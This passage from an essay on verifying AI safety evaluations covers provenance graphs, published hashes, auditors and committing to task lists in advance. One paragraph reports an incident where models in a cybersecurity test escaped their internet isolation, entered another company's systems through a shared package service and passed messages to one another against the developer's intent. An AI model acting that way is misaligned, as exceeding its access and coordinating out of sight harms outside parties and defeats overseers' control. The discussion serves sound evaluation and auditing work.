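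Once somebody discovers the error, a provenance graph becomes useful again. If the environment has its own node, a query can list every run that used it after the faulty setting took effect. The results of those runs become suspect, and investigators can search the stored interactions for signs of outside contact. If the logs capture every route for such contact, investigators could then clear the runs that show none.

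An incident during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July exposed a different gap. OpenAI's models got past the controls separating them from the internet and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They went through a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

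Those messages matter for the statistics as well as security. If one run can leave a solution where others will find it, the runs are no longer independent, and a confidence interval like the one for G5 would probably be too narrow. If a manifest listed the package service as an input to every run, a reviewer would at least have a reason to ask whether the agents could write to it.

### Letting outsiders confirm which system was tested

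The records discussed so far stay with the developer. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, focuses on people outside the company. In Tang's description of current practice, a lab may publish a safety case before a release, invite auditors to test its claims, and then publish the assessments in a system card. Outsiders may be able to read the source code of the auditors' tools, but they can't confirm that the tested system is the one they are using or that the published transcript is complete.

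Tang compares this with operating systems, where each component has a hash and a reproducible build, meaning that anybody who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The comparison is somewhat generous to proprietary systems, because people without the source code can't repeat the build and can only check that their copy has the published hash. Even a published hash would be an advance for AI models, and it would replace the "X" in DeepMind's claim with a value that others could compare.

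Publishing the model's weights would let outsiders compute the hash themselves. But Tang, whom SpaceXAI invited to help release the "For You" recommendation engine, writes that releasing only the running weights could have led to fraud and would not have established which system the company had released. Tang wants to combine "structured transparency", which lets people verify particular facts about a system without seeing everything else, with public replay of the tests.

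Someone who uses a model through an online service has no model file to check, so the service has to prove what it is running. The trusted execution environments that Schnabl and colleagues used are one way to do this. Scores also vary between runs, so an outsider who replays an evaluation and gets a different score has not shown that the original was false.

A hash doesn't show whether a set of transcripts is complete either. A developer could run 400 tasks, remove 20 embarrassing transcripts and publish a hash of the remaining 380, which would still match the file. To prevent this, the developer could publish a hash of the full task list before the evaluation and later give the list to an auditor, who would count the transcripts against it. The developer would also have to commit in advance to the number of runs.
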